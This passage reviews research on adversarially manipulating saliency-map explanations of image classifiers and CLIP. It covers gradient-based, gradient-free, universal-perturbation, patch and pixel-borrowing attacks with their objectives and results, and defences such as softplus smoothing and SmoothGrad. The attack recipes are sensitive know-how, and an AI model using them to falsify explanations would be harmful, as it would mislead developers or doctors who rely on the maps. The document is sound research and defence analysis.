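The correlations are higher than one might expect from such a strong attack. The attack leaves most of the ordering intact because it targets only the top pixels, a small part of the picture. Integrated gradients did better than gradient times input throughout, as Ghorbani and colleagues also found. SmoothGrad did best on ImageNet but had the lowest correlation of the three on CIFAR-10.

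Wang and colleagues describe their top-k scores as the overlap between the two sets of top pixels, but their formula computes the share of the new map's total score that falls on the original top pixels, so even an unchanged map would score below 1.

An attack on integrated gradients also takes more computation, because every map requires many gradients. With Ghorbani and colleagues' settings of 100 gradients per map and 300 steps, one photograph takes 30,000 gradient evaluations, and the attacker must differentiate through all of them. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses an adapted version of the attack on small pictures but leaves out ImageNet, on the grounds that such attacks do not scale to large images. Two teams had already run them on ImageNet, so the obstacle is presumably computing time.

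An attacker can often fool integrated gradients with less computation by targeting the plain gradient map instead. Wang and colleagues perturbed 200 ImageNet photographs, targeting only their plain gradient maps, then computed other maps for the same pictures. The integrated-gradients maps also changed considerably, while the SmoothGrad maps changed less. Both this approach and attacking integrated gradients directly require the network's gradients. Later attacks do not, and some target models that match pictures with text.

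### Copying the map of another photograph

Dombrowski and colleagues start from two photographs, for example a dog and a cat. They compute the cat's saliency map, call it the target $h^t$, and adjust the photograph of the dog until its own map looks like the target. The adjusted photograph $x'$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert g(f,x') - h^t \big\rVert^2 + \gamma \, \big\lVert f(x') - f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

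The first part is small when the dog's map matches the cat's. The second part is small when the network's output $f$, here the probabilities of all the classes, stays the same. This is stricter than Ghorbani and colleagues' requirement that the top class stay the same. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two parts.

The loss has no term for the size of the perturbation, but the search starts at the original photograph and moves in small steps, which in practice keeps the result close to it. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus during the search, then tested the resulting images on the original ReLU network.

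They attacked six explanation methods on a pretrained VGG16: plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, and pattern attribution multiplies the weights by learned patterns before passing the signal back. For each method, they manipulated 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs in 500 to 1,500 steps each.

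They report the similarities as plots, from which one can read approximate ranges:

| Comparison | Structural similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated map and target map | About 0.6 to 0.9 | About 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Manipulated photograph and original photograph | About 0.9 or higher | About 0.99 or higher |

The mean squared difference between the photographs was below about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This corresponds to a typical change of at most 8 brightness steps, similar to the larger caps in the other attack. Every photograph kept its class, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001, so someone monitoring the network's output would see almost no change.

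Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results for gradient maps on ResNet18, AlexNet and DenseNet121, and also manipulated relevance maps on CIFAR-10. For plain gradients on the four ImageNet networks, the plots show correlations with the target map of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. At the lower end, the manipulated map is probably a recognisable but poor copy of the target.

Wang and colleagues reran this attack alongside the top-k attack and found that both changed the original maps by almost the same amount. On ImageNet, the correlation between the new and original gradient-times-input maps averaged 0.58 under both attacks, although only the first makes the map resemble a chosen picture.

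### Uninformative and false maps

Dombrowski and colleagues call Ghorbani and colleagues' perturbations untargeted because they change the map in an unstructured way. This description fits the top-k and centre-of-mass versions, which usually produce passive fooling. The old highlights disappear, and new ones appear wherever the network's gradients allow. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves call the maps in their first examples meaningless.

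A manipulated map that highlights the cloud above a truck is an example of active fooling, because it suggests a false but believable explanation. Image networks sometimes do rely on backgrounds, so a developer could easily believe that the network recognises trucks by the sky, and might spend weeks collecting new training photographs to fix a fault it doesn't have.

An attacker can use map copying for active fooling, but whether the copied map deceives anyone depends on the target. One of Dombrowski and colleagues' targets was an image of the text "this explanation was manipulated", which nobody would mistake for a real saliency map. A cat-shaped highlight on a photograph of a dog would also look odd. On a medical scan, though, an attacker could copy the map of another patient's scan, putting a highlight of plausible size and shape in the wrong place and leading a doctor who trusted it to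 examine healthy tissue.

### Why the gradient moves when the output hardly does

A model that outputs the larger of its two inputs, $f = \max(a, b)$, needs only one ReLU unit, since $\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$.

| Input $(a, b)$ | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $(1.000,\ 0.990)$ | 1.000 | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(0.995,\ 0.996)$ | 0.996 | $(0, 1)$ |

Neither input changed by more than 0.006, and the output fell by 0.4%, but all the importance moved from $a$ to $b$. The function has a kink along the line $a = b$, where its value is continuous but its slope jumps. A ReLU network consists of a huge number of linear pieces joined at such kinks. As Sarpong and Commey put it, the prediction is piecewise linear and the gradient map is piecewise constant. The map therefore stays the same within each piece and changes suddenly at the edge.

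This also shows why the attackers needed softplus. At $(1.000, 0.990)$, the map stays at $(1, 0)$ when either input changes a little, so nothing indicates where the edge lies. The smooth version of the same function is

$$f_\beta = b + \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta (a-b)}\big)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a sharper bend. With $\beta = 100$, the map at the same point is $(0.73, 0.27)$, and each increase of 0.001 in $b$ shifts about 0.02 of the score from $a$ to $b$. The attacker now knows which way to go.

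For a smooth function, the second derivatives limit how much the map can change. Collect them in a matrix $H$, called the Hessian, which describes how each entry of the gradient responds to each input. Adding up these responses along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ gives the total change in the gradient:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\, \delta \; dt$$

A symmetric matrix stretches a vector by at most its largest eigenvalue in absolute size. If $\lambda$ is the largest such value anywhere on the line, then

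$$\lVert \nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \lambda \, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

Wang and colleagues state the same bound using only the curvature at $x$, which makes it an approximation for small perturbations.

In the example, $\lambda$ is at most $\beta/2$ and the perturbation has a length of 0.0078. With $\beta = 100$, the change in the map is therefore bounded by 0.39. The map moves from $(0.73, 0.27)$ to $(0.48, 0.52)$, a change of 0.36. As $\beta$ grows and the bend sharpens into a kink, the bound grows without limit and no longer constrains how much the map can change.

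The output behaves differently. To second order, it changes by

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

An attacker can choose a perturbation at right angles to the gradient, which makes the first term zero. If the curvature in that direction is 100 and the perturbation has length 0.01, the output changes by about 0.005 while the gradient changes by about 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are many such directions.

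### The bound along a surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically, for an attacker who keeps the output exactly constant. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. For $\max(a,b) = 1$, this surface is a line that runs up from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, then left to $(0, 1)$. Moving along it from $(1.000, 0.990)$ around the corner to $(0.999, 1.000)$ keeps the output at exactly 1 but flips the gradient from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. This requires a slightly larger change than before, because $b$ has to move by 0.010.

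Dombrowski and colleagues scale the gradient to length 1, since only the relative importance of the pixels matters, and call the result $n$. The curvature of the surface is the rate at which $n$ turns per unit of distance travelled. On a circle of radius $r$, for example, it is $1/r$. Adding up the turns along the shortest path on the surface between two inputs $p$ and $q$ gives the first half of their bound:

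$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \le |\kappa| \, d(p,q) \le \beta \, C \, d(p,q)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood and $d(p,q)$ is the length of the path. The second half comes from differentiating a softplus network twice. Every term in the result contains one factor of $\beta$ and a product of weights. Dividing by the smallest gradient length nearby gives a bound on the curvature, with a constant $C$ that depends on the network's weights.

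The path length in the bound can be much greater than the straight-line distance, because the surface may bend and fold. Two photographs that look identical may therefore lie far apart on it and have very different maps. Lowering $\beta$ tightens the bound, so Dombrowski and colleagues also propose softplus as a defence.

The bound explains the effect better than it predicts its size. It guarantees stable maps where curvature is low, but it doesn't prove that attacks will succeed where curvature is high. The constant $C$ also multiplies together the sizes of the weights in all the layers, so for a deep network it is probably far too large for the bound to be useful for a particular photograph.

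### How the size of the input and the choice of network matter

Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute this vulnerability to the large number of inputs. They consider a model with a single nonlinear unit, $f = h(w \cdot x)$. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot x$ changes by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. This equals $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ if the weight vector has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equal in size. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224-by-224 photograph, the same invisible change to each input has about seven times the effect on $w \cdot x$ for the larger picture. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the same one-unit model to show that the stability of both gradient and integrated-gradients maps depends on the curvature of $h$ and the size of the weights.

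But this model cannot really be fooled, because its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. A perturbation raises or lowers all the scores by the same percentage, so the map would not change at all after Ghorbani and colleagues' scaling. An attacker needs a network with at least two parts that respond to different inputs, as $a$ and $b$ do in $\max(a, b)$, and a perturbation that shifts the balance between them. The argument from $\sqrt{d}$ explains only why small changes to many pixels add up to enough to shift that balance.

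Experimental support for the role of input size is mixed. Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 pictures harder to attack than ImageNet photographs, as they expected. Wang and colleagues found that rank correlations on CIFAR-10 were only slightly higher for gradient times input and integrated gradients, and clearly lower for SmoothGrad. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the networks also differed.

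A deeper network also lets the attacker change the map without changing the prediction much. In the one-unit model, the direction that changes the gradient most is also the one that changes the output most. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a real network and found them close to perpendicular. The curvature argument depends on this separation, which allows a perturbation to change the map substantially while barely affecting the class score.

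How far a small perturbation can turn a gradient map depends on the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, searched for the small perturbation that turns the map furthest from its original direction, with a penalty for changing the prediction. Their scale runs from 0 for no change to about 2 for a complete reversal. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the average was 0.61 for an ordinarily trained ResNet50 and 0.11 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. If the prediction stays fixed, those figures correspond to turns of about 35 and 6 degrees.

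Both networks in this comparison used ReLU units, so smoother units don't explain the difference. The results also varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ResNet50. A training penalty meant to reduce curvature brought the ResNet50's average down to 0.11, which is good evidence that curvature is a large part of the cause. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that maps made from a transformer's attention weights behave differently, and that how far an attacker can move them depends mainly on how narrowly the network can concentrate its attention.

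### Whether the model or the explanation method is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that both maps are correct and that the large difference between them comes from the network rather than from broken explanation methods. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, and the perturbation changes that input. In the example, a tiny increase in $a$ at $(0.995, 0.996)$ has no effect on the output, while a tiny increase in $b$ raises the output by the same amount. The gradient there is $(0, 1)$, so a method that still reported $(1, 0)$ would be wrong.

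Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) take this reply further in *Rethinking Robustness*. They object that the usual tests rely on the assumption that pictures that look alike to a person are also alike to the network. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised the share to 85%. An explanation method that gave all these copies the same map would hide a change in the network's behaviour. They propose comparing maps only between inputs that are close together and get nearly the same score for the predicted class, and averaging the differences over many such inputs.

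That is a sensible way to keep a network's classification errors from counting against the explanation method, but it doesn't remove the problem at kinks. The two inputs to $\max(a, b)$ have outputs of 1.000 and 0.996, so they would count as similar under any reasonable tolerance, even though their gradients have nothing in common. Dombrowski and colleagues' manipulated photographs would probably pass too, because their tests on four networks held the class scores nearly constant along with the probabilities. Averaging makes the test more lenient, since an attacker would not choose most of a photograph's neighbours. The result measures how often a map changes by accident and is little guide to the worst change an attacker could cause.

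The reply also gives the explanation method too little of the blame. Other methods applied to the same function at the same two inputs give very different results:

| Explanation method | Map at $(1.000, 0.990)$ | Map at $(0.995, 0.996)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $(0, 0)$ | $(1.000, 0)$ | $(0, 0.996)$ |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 0.1 | $(0.53, 0.47)$ | $(0.50, 0.50)$ |
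| SHAP, reference sample $(0, 0)$ | $(0.505, 0.495)$ | $(0.4975, 0.4985)$ |

Integrated gradients flips completely because the straight line from the baseline to the input stays on one side of the kink. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for why attacks on plain gradients also work on integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages gradients from both sides of the kink, so the two inputs nearly tie. SHAP averages each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs can be added. At the first point, adding $a$ first raises the output by 1.000 and then adding $b$ has no effect, while adding $b$ first raises it by 0.990 and then adding $a$ raises it by another 0.010.

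Each row is a correct calculation for the same unchanged function, so the function alone can't account for the size of the jump. The gradient measures the effect of infinitely small changes, and near a kink it is accurate only for those. Most people who look at a map want to know what the network relied on in the picture as a whole, so a near tie is more useful to them. Even so, the top-ranked input also changes from $a$ to $b$ in the SHAP scores, so a test based on top-1 overlap would record complete failure even though the SHAP map barely changed.

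Such changes can also occur without an attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues mention measurement bias as a possible source, and a slightly different camera or scanner could push an input across a kink. A doctor who sees the map of only one scan cannot tell how close that scan is to a kink.

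## Input attacks with less access, visible patches and vision-language models

The attacks by Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. required the network's gradients and the exact picture to be attacked. Someone with a motive to falsify a map may have much less access. For example, a patient might be able to edit a scan before sending it to an insurer, but not download the insurer's network.

### One perturbation for many pictures

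An attacker who tampers with a camera has to choose the perturbation before anyone takes the photographs. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute a single perturbation $\delta$ from $n$ sample pictures and add it to every later one:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(g(f,x_i),\, g(f,x_i+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

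$D$, the squared distance between two maps, is lowest when $\delta$ is zero, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia avoid this by adding a little random noise to each picture. In a second version, they find the direction in which each sample picture's map changes fastest, then use the one direction that best fits them all.

The table gives their results for a VGG16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each number is the length of the change in the map divided by the length of the original map, averaged over test pictures. For pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, the limit on $\delta$ allows a typical change of about 9 brightness steps.

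| Perturbation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Universal, designed to cause wrong predictions | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Universal, designed to change maps | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Designed for each picture | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The universal perturbation's effect is about halfway between that of random noise and that of an attack tailored to each picture. On a MobileNet, noise alone changed the gradient maps by 0.66, so the universal perturbation (0.72) added little.

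The formula doesn't require the predictions to stay the same, so some of the change may come from pictures that the network now classifies differently. This is more likely because a perturbation designed to cause wrong predictions did nearly as well. The attacker still needs gradients to compute $\delta$, but only once. Adding $\delta$ to pictures afterwards requires no access to the network.

### Searching with only outputs and maps

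*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) presents AttaXAI, an attack that needs no gradients. It works on any system that returns its output scores and a saliency map for each picture submitted. Like the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, it adjusts one photograph until its map resembles another's, using a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that also penalises changes in the output.

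They find out how to adjust the photograph by trial and error. Around the current version $\hat x$ they draw $N$ copies with random changes $\epsilon_n$ of typical size $\sigma$, submit them all and calculate the loss for each. The results give an estimate of the slope of the loss:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat x) \approx \frac{1}{N \sigma^2} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(\hat x + \epsilon_n)\, \epsilon_n$$

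Suppose the picture has one pixel, and the attacker tries changes of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, which give losses of 3 and 5. The estimate is $(0.3 - 0.5)/(2 \times 0.01) = -10$. The loss falls as the pixel gets brighter, so the attacker brightens it and repeats. Because the copies are spread out, a few can fall on the other side of a kink in a ReLU network, and the attacker can learn from them how the map changes there. An attacker using gradients needs softplus to get that information.

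Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 submissions per picture, though in many runs the map stopped getting closer to its target after about 25,000. At one submission per second, the full budget would take 14 hours. A provider who checked the logs would find 50,000 nearly identical pictures.

They attacked VGG16 and MobileNet on CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and VGG16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. For each combination of network and explanation method, they used 100 random pairs of pictures. Every attacked picture kept its class, and in their examples the copied maps look almost identical to the targets.

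The average results are less impressive. On ImageNet with VGG16, allowing 50,000 submissions instead of 10,000 reduced the mean squared error of the copied map by a third, but more than tripled the mean squared change in the picture, from 0.010 to 0.033. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger figure means a typical change of 46 brightness steps out of 255, which would be easy to see. If Vitrack Tamam and colleagues measured the change after the usual normalisation for these networks, as seems more likely, the typical change is about 10 steps.

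The final error in the map, $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$, should be compared with the scores, which are also very small. If the scores in each map add up to 1, as the sizes of the errors on large and small pictures suggest, the average score is about 0.00002 and the typical error about 0.00003. The copies therefore probably reproduce the broad shape of the target but not its individual pixels. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not always make a copy more convincing.

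Plain gradient maps were the easiest to copy on every network. Guided backpropagation maps were the hardest to copy on VGG16 and MobileNet, with an error about ten times that of the other methods on VGG16 with ImageNet. But on Inception-v3, they were one of the two easiest types to copy.

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also used a search without gradients but ranked the saliency methods differently. Its genetic algorithm keeps a population of 1,000 perturbed copies of a picture. It favours copies that keep the original class and whose maps differ most from the original map, swaps half of the pixels between pairs of them, randomly alters a few more pixels and repeats this for 500 rounds. On 100 handwritten digits, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were the most robust, while guided backpropagation and gradient times input did badly. Huang and colleagues also applied the algorithm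 to LIME and SHAP and found that small perturbations can change those maps too.

The two rankings don't strictly contradict each other, since AttaXAI is designed to produce a particular map, while any large change counts as success for the genetic algorithm. Still, choosing guided backpropagation for its robustness based on AttaXAI's results would be unwise.

Huang and colleagues also compared the search with random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of about 8 brightness steps, the search lowered the average correlation between the old and new maps to 0.02. A random perturbation within the same cap typically had about one chance in 100 million of lowering the correlation below 0.4 without changing the class. Random guessing is therefore impractical for an attacker without gradients, and half a million trials per picture is a lot to submit to someone else's system.

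### Borrowing pixels from another picture

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, replace the search with a single calculation. To attack a photograph of a dog, the attacker first looks up which class the network ranks second, say "cat". From a collection of cat photographs, the attacker picks the one that the network most confidently classifies as a cat, and obtains its saliency map. The attacker then takes the pixels with the highest positive scores and mixes them faintly into the same positions in the photograph of the dog:

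$$\hat x_i = (1 - \alpha)\, x_i + \alpha\, \bar x_i$$

Here $\bar x$ is the cat photograph, and all other pixels stay unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.06$, no pixel value can change by more than 15 brightness steps. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the strongest setting in the experiments, the limit is 38.

The attacker must run the network on the whole collection to find the cat image it classifies most confidently, but can then reuse that image for other pictures. Borrowing from the runner-up class seems sound, since on CIFAR-10 it changed the maps at least as much as borrowing from any other class. The attacker cannot control what the new map shows, so the result is normally passive fooling.

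Pesce and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all the scores and divide by the original map's total. By this measure, a map that goes from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$ has changed by 100%. They compared eXIAA with random noise on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for $\alpha = 0.06$ with the top 20% of the positive pixels. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference inputs.

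| Network and explanation method | Change in map: eXIAA / noise | Change in confidence: eXIAA / noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 69% / 58% | 3.3% / 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 67% / 58% | 3.2% / 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16, gradient | 85% / 49% | 2.1% / 0.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 129% / 69% | 3.3% / 0.7% |

On ResNet-18, most of the effect does not require borrowed pixels. When Pesce and colleagues changed only the top 1% or 5% of pixels, the hardest version to see, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than eXIAA did at every value of $\alpha$. Noise at double the strength ($\alpha = 0.12$) changed these maps by 77% and the confidence by 2.9%. Both figures are better than eXIAA's in the table, though stronger noise is also easier to see.

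eXIAA has a much clearer advantage on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but it also disturbs the prediction more than noise of the same strength does. At the strongest setting, noise changed the transformer's DeepLIFT SHAP maps by 122% and its confidence by only 2.7%. Part of eXIAA's advantage may therefore come from disturbing the network more in general.

### Visible patches

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used a visible patch instead of an invisible change to the image. The garishly coloured patch measured 64 by 64 pixels and covered one corner of each photograph, about 8% of the picture. Earlier researchers had designed such patches to make a network report a chosen class. In one example, the network classifies a photograph of a French bulldog as a "soccer ball". This attack differs from fooling as defined here because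 it changes the prediction on purpose.

The patch gives the experiment something that is usually missing, a known cause. Only the patch has changed, so it must be responsible for the label "soccer ball". With an ordinary adversarial patch, the Grad-CAM map for the new label does highlight it, which would alert anyone who looked. Subramanya and colleagues therefore designed patches that also keep the map dark where the patch is:

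$$\min_{z} \; \ell(\tilde x; t) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in m} \hat g(f, \tilde x)_{ij}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the photograph with the patch $z$ in the area $m$, and $\ell$ is small when the network predicts the target class $t$. The map $\hat g$ is the Grad-CAM map for that class, scaled to sum to 1. Minimising the objective requires the network's gradients and takes 750 steps per photograph.

The table gives the share of the map's total score that falls inside the patch, and how often the network predicted the target class. A map that spread its score evenly would put 8.2% inside the patch. GAIN is a version of VGG19 trained with object outlines to produce better Grad-CAM maps.

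| Network | Score inside patch: ordinary / hidden | Target class reported: ordinary / hidden |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3% / 6.8% | 100.0% / 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% / 8.2% | 100.0% / 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% / 5.3% | 99.9% / 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.9% / 3.2% | 94.3% / 94.7% |

In the hidden version, the map highlights other parts of the photograph. The patch is still visible, and an unusually dark corner in the map could also look suspicious. Subramanya and colleagues made another version that draws some of the highlight to the opposite corner to make the map more even. With this version, the patch got 15% of the score, and the network reported the target class for 83.5% of photographs.

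They also trained patches that work on photographs not used in training, one for each of 20 target classes on GAIN. None got more than 3.7% of the score, and 19 of them produced the target class at least 84% of the time. An ordinary patch for "bus", trained for comparison, succeeded on 92.6% of photographs and got 0.0% of the score, so Grad-CAM can evidently miss the cause of a prediction even when the attacker does not try to hide it.

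As with Heo and colleagues' border maps, the map might still describe the network's late layer correctly, but that is of little help to someone looking for the pixels that caused the error.

A better way to find hidden patches is to slide a small black box over the photograph and record how the prediction changes. On GAIN, hidden patches got 31.6% of the score in maps made this way, compared with 80.4% for ordinary patches. Subramanya and colleagues count this as a successful transfer of the attack, but the hidden patch's share of the score is still several times its share of the image area. The simplest test is to cover the patch and see whether the label changes back.

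### Moving the similarity maps of CLIP

CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and labels a picture with the text whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. It also computes an embedding for each small square tile of the picture. Comparing each tile's embedding with that of a text such as "bench" gives a saliency map of where the picture matches the text.

The label depends on the embedding of the whole picture and the map on those of the tiles, so an attacker can try to change the tiles while keeping the whole nearly the same. X-Shift, the attack in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, does this with a text of the attacker's choice, such as "ground". If $s_i$ is the similarity between tile $i$ and that text, the main part of the loss is

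$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} s_i \; + \; \frac{\alpha}{P-K} \sum_{i \notin \text{top } K} s_i$$

where $P$ is the number of tiles. Minimising it makes the $K$ tiles that best match "ground" match it even better, and the others less well. Further terms preserve the original label, make each tile resemble "ground" more than any other text, and concentrate the highlight. After every step, the attack undoes all but the largest pixel changes. In one example, CLIP still reports a bench, but the highlight has moved from the bench to the background.

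The experiments cover three versions of CLIP and three photo datasets. They use intersection over union to measure the overlap between the top tiles before and after the attack. The middle column of the table converts this to the share of top tiles common to both maps.

| Photographs | Intersection over union | Top tiles in common | Largest change in any probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 62% to 71% | 0.004 |
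| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 71% to 76% | Below 0.001 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 84% to 93% | Below 0.001 |

The effect on Flickr30k is modest, with at most about one in six top tiles dropping out, and even on ImageNet most top tiles stayed in place. The overlap also seems to be calculated from the map for the attacker's text. If so, it measures how far the map for "ground" moved, but a viewer who wanted to know why CLIP reported a bench would look at the map for "bench".

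The tiny changes in probability are weaker evidence of a stable prediction than they appear. In a comparison on MS-COCO, a standard one-step adversarial attack changed CLIP's label without moving any probability by more than 0.0016. The probabilities were presumably spread so evenly over the possible labels that a very small shift could change which label ranked first. X-Shift did keep the label in that comparison while changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps.

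It is also unclear how much of the change comes from the loss term meant to move the map. The share of top tiles that stayed the same was 88% with the complete loss and 84% without that term, so by the paper's own measure the map moved further without it. The paper nevertheless interprets this test as proof that the term is necessary.

X-Shift uses CLIP's gradients at every step, so it needs as much access to the model as the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. Anyone can get that access to CLIP by downloading its weights. The X-Shift paper nevertheless calls the attack "grey-box" and stresses that it doesn't modify the model's weights.

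Someone attacking a private system could compute the perturbation on a related public model. Perturbations made for one version of CLIP had less effect on the other two, where 74% to 92% of the top tiles stayed the same, compared with 61% to 73% on the version they were made for. The best transfer, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, was almost as strong as the attack on ViT-B/32.

### Access, visibility and effect compared

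The table starts with the attacks that need the most access. Brightness steps are on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Visibility | Effect on the map | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patch (Subramanya and colleagues) | Gradients and the picture, or sample pictures for a universal patch | Obvious, 8% of the picture | Score inside the patch falls from 76% to 7% on VGG19 | Changes on purpose |
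| X-Shift | Gradients of CLIP, or of a related version, and the picture | Up to 4 steps in one comparison | 62% to 93% of top tiles stay | Label kept in that comparison |
| Universal perturbation (Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia) | Gradients and sample pictures | About 9 steps | Gradient map changes by 0.60 on VGG16, against 0.41 for noise | Not held fixed |
| Genetic search (Huang and colleagues) | Outputs and maps for up to 500,000 trials | Up to 8 steps on CIFAR-10 | Correlation with the old map falls to 0.02 on CIFAR-10 | Class kept |
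| AttaXAI | Outputs and maps for up to 50,000 trials | Probably about 10 steps | Rough copy of a chosen map | Class kept |
| eXIAA | Outputs, a collection of pictures and the map of one of them | Up to 15 steps at $\alpha = 0.06$ | DeepLIFT SHAP map changes by 67% on ResNet-18 and 129% on ViT-B/16, against 58% and 69% for noise | Confidence changes by about 3% |

The attacks can't be ranked by strength because their effects are measured too differently, but less access does not always mean less control over the map. AttaXAI can target a chosen map without gradients, which eXIAA can't do, but it needs many trials.

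A company can withhold gradients by keeping its network private, but if it returns a saliency map with every prediction, attackers can still use AttaXAI. It could limit the number of submissions, though this would hardly affect eXIAA. It could also show the maps only to its own staff, and outsiders would then have to rely on perturbations computed on a similar public network. The CLIP results suggest that these perturbations can work between closely related networks, but they provide little evidence about a private network with a different design and training data.

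## Defences against perturbed inputs

A provider who has to show saliency maps to outsiders can still try to make the maps harder to disturb. Projecting a map onto the data manifold, or bounding it over a set of weights, guards against changes to the model. The provider can guard against changes to the input image by smoothing the explanation, training the network differently, averaging several explanation methods or certifying individual pixels.

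### Smoothing the explanation

Gradient maps change suddenly at the kinks of a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus instead of ReLU, while the original network still makes the predictions. A lower sharpness $\beta$ smooths the map more, and they found that a value around 1 works well.

The table shows the effect on $\max(a, b)$ at the two neighbouring inputs where the ordinary gradient flips.

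| Model behind the map | Output at $(1.000, 0.990)$ | Gradient at $(1.000, 0.990)$ | Gradient at $(0.995, 0.996)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ itself | 1.000 | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 1.003 | $(0.73, 0.27)$ | $(0.48, 0.52)$ |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 1.064 | $(0.525, 0.475)$ | $(0.498, 0.502)$ |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 1.688 | $(0.502, 0.498)$ | $(0.500, 0.500)$ |

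With a sharpness of 10, the map changes by 0.04 between the two inputs, compared with 1.41 for the ordinary gradient. The highest score still shifts from $a$ to $b$, but the two scores are so close that a viewer would hardly see a difference.

The smoothed map describes the smoothed model, not the deployed one. Even with $\beta = 10$, the smoothed model's output is 6% too high. Heavier smoothing also hides real differences. At $(1, 0.5)$, the deployed model's output does not depend on $b$, and would not until $b$ doubled. Softplus gives a nearly correct $(0.993, 0.007)$ with $\beta = 10$, but $(0.62, 0.38)$ with $\beta = 1$. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that using one network to classify and another to explain defeats the purpose of the explanation.

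Swapping softplus into a trained network can lower its accuracy, by an amount that depends on the network. When Mehrpanah and colleagues did this to a ResNet50, its maps became almost impossible to disturb, but its accuracy on the ten classes of Imagenette fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than chance. The same swap lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by eight percentage points. Dombrowski and colleagues had more success with gradually lowering $\beta$, which brought the maps of manipulated photographs back close to the originals for every explanation method they had attacked.

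SmoothGrad does nearly the same thing by adding noise to the input. For a network with a single unit, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over noise gives exactly the softplus gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla f(x - \epsilon)\big] = \nabla f_{\beta / \lVert w \rVert}(x)$$

The noise $\epsilon$ is approximately normally distributed, with a spread of about $1.7/\beta$. In the example, a softplus sharpness of 10 corresponds to noise of about 0.12 on each input. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, where SmoothGrad and softplus only produce similar-looking maps. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 gradients per map, while softplus needs one.

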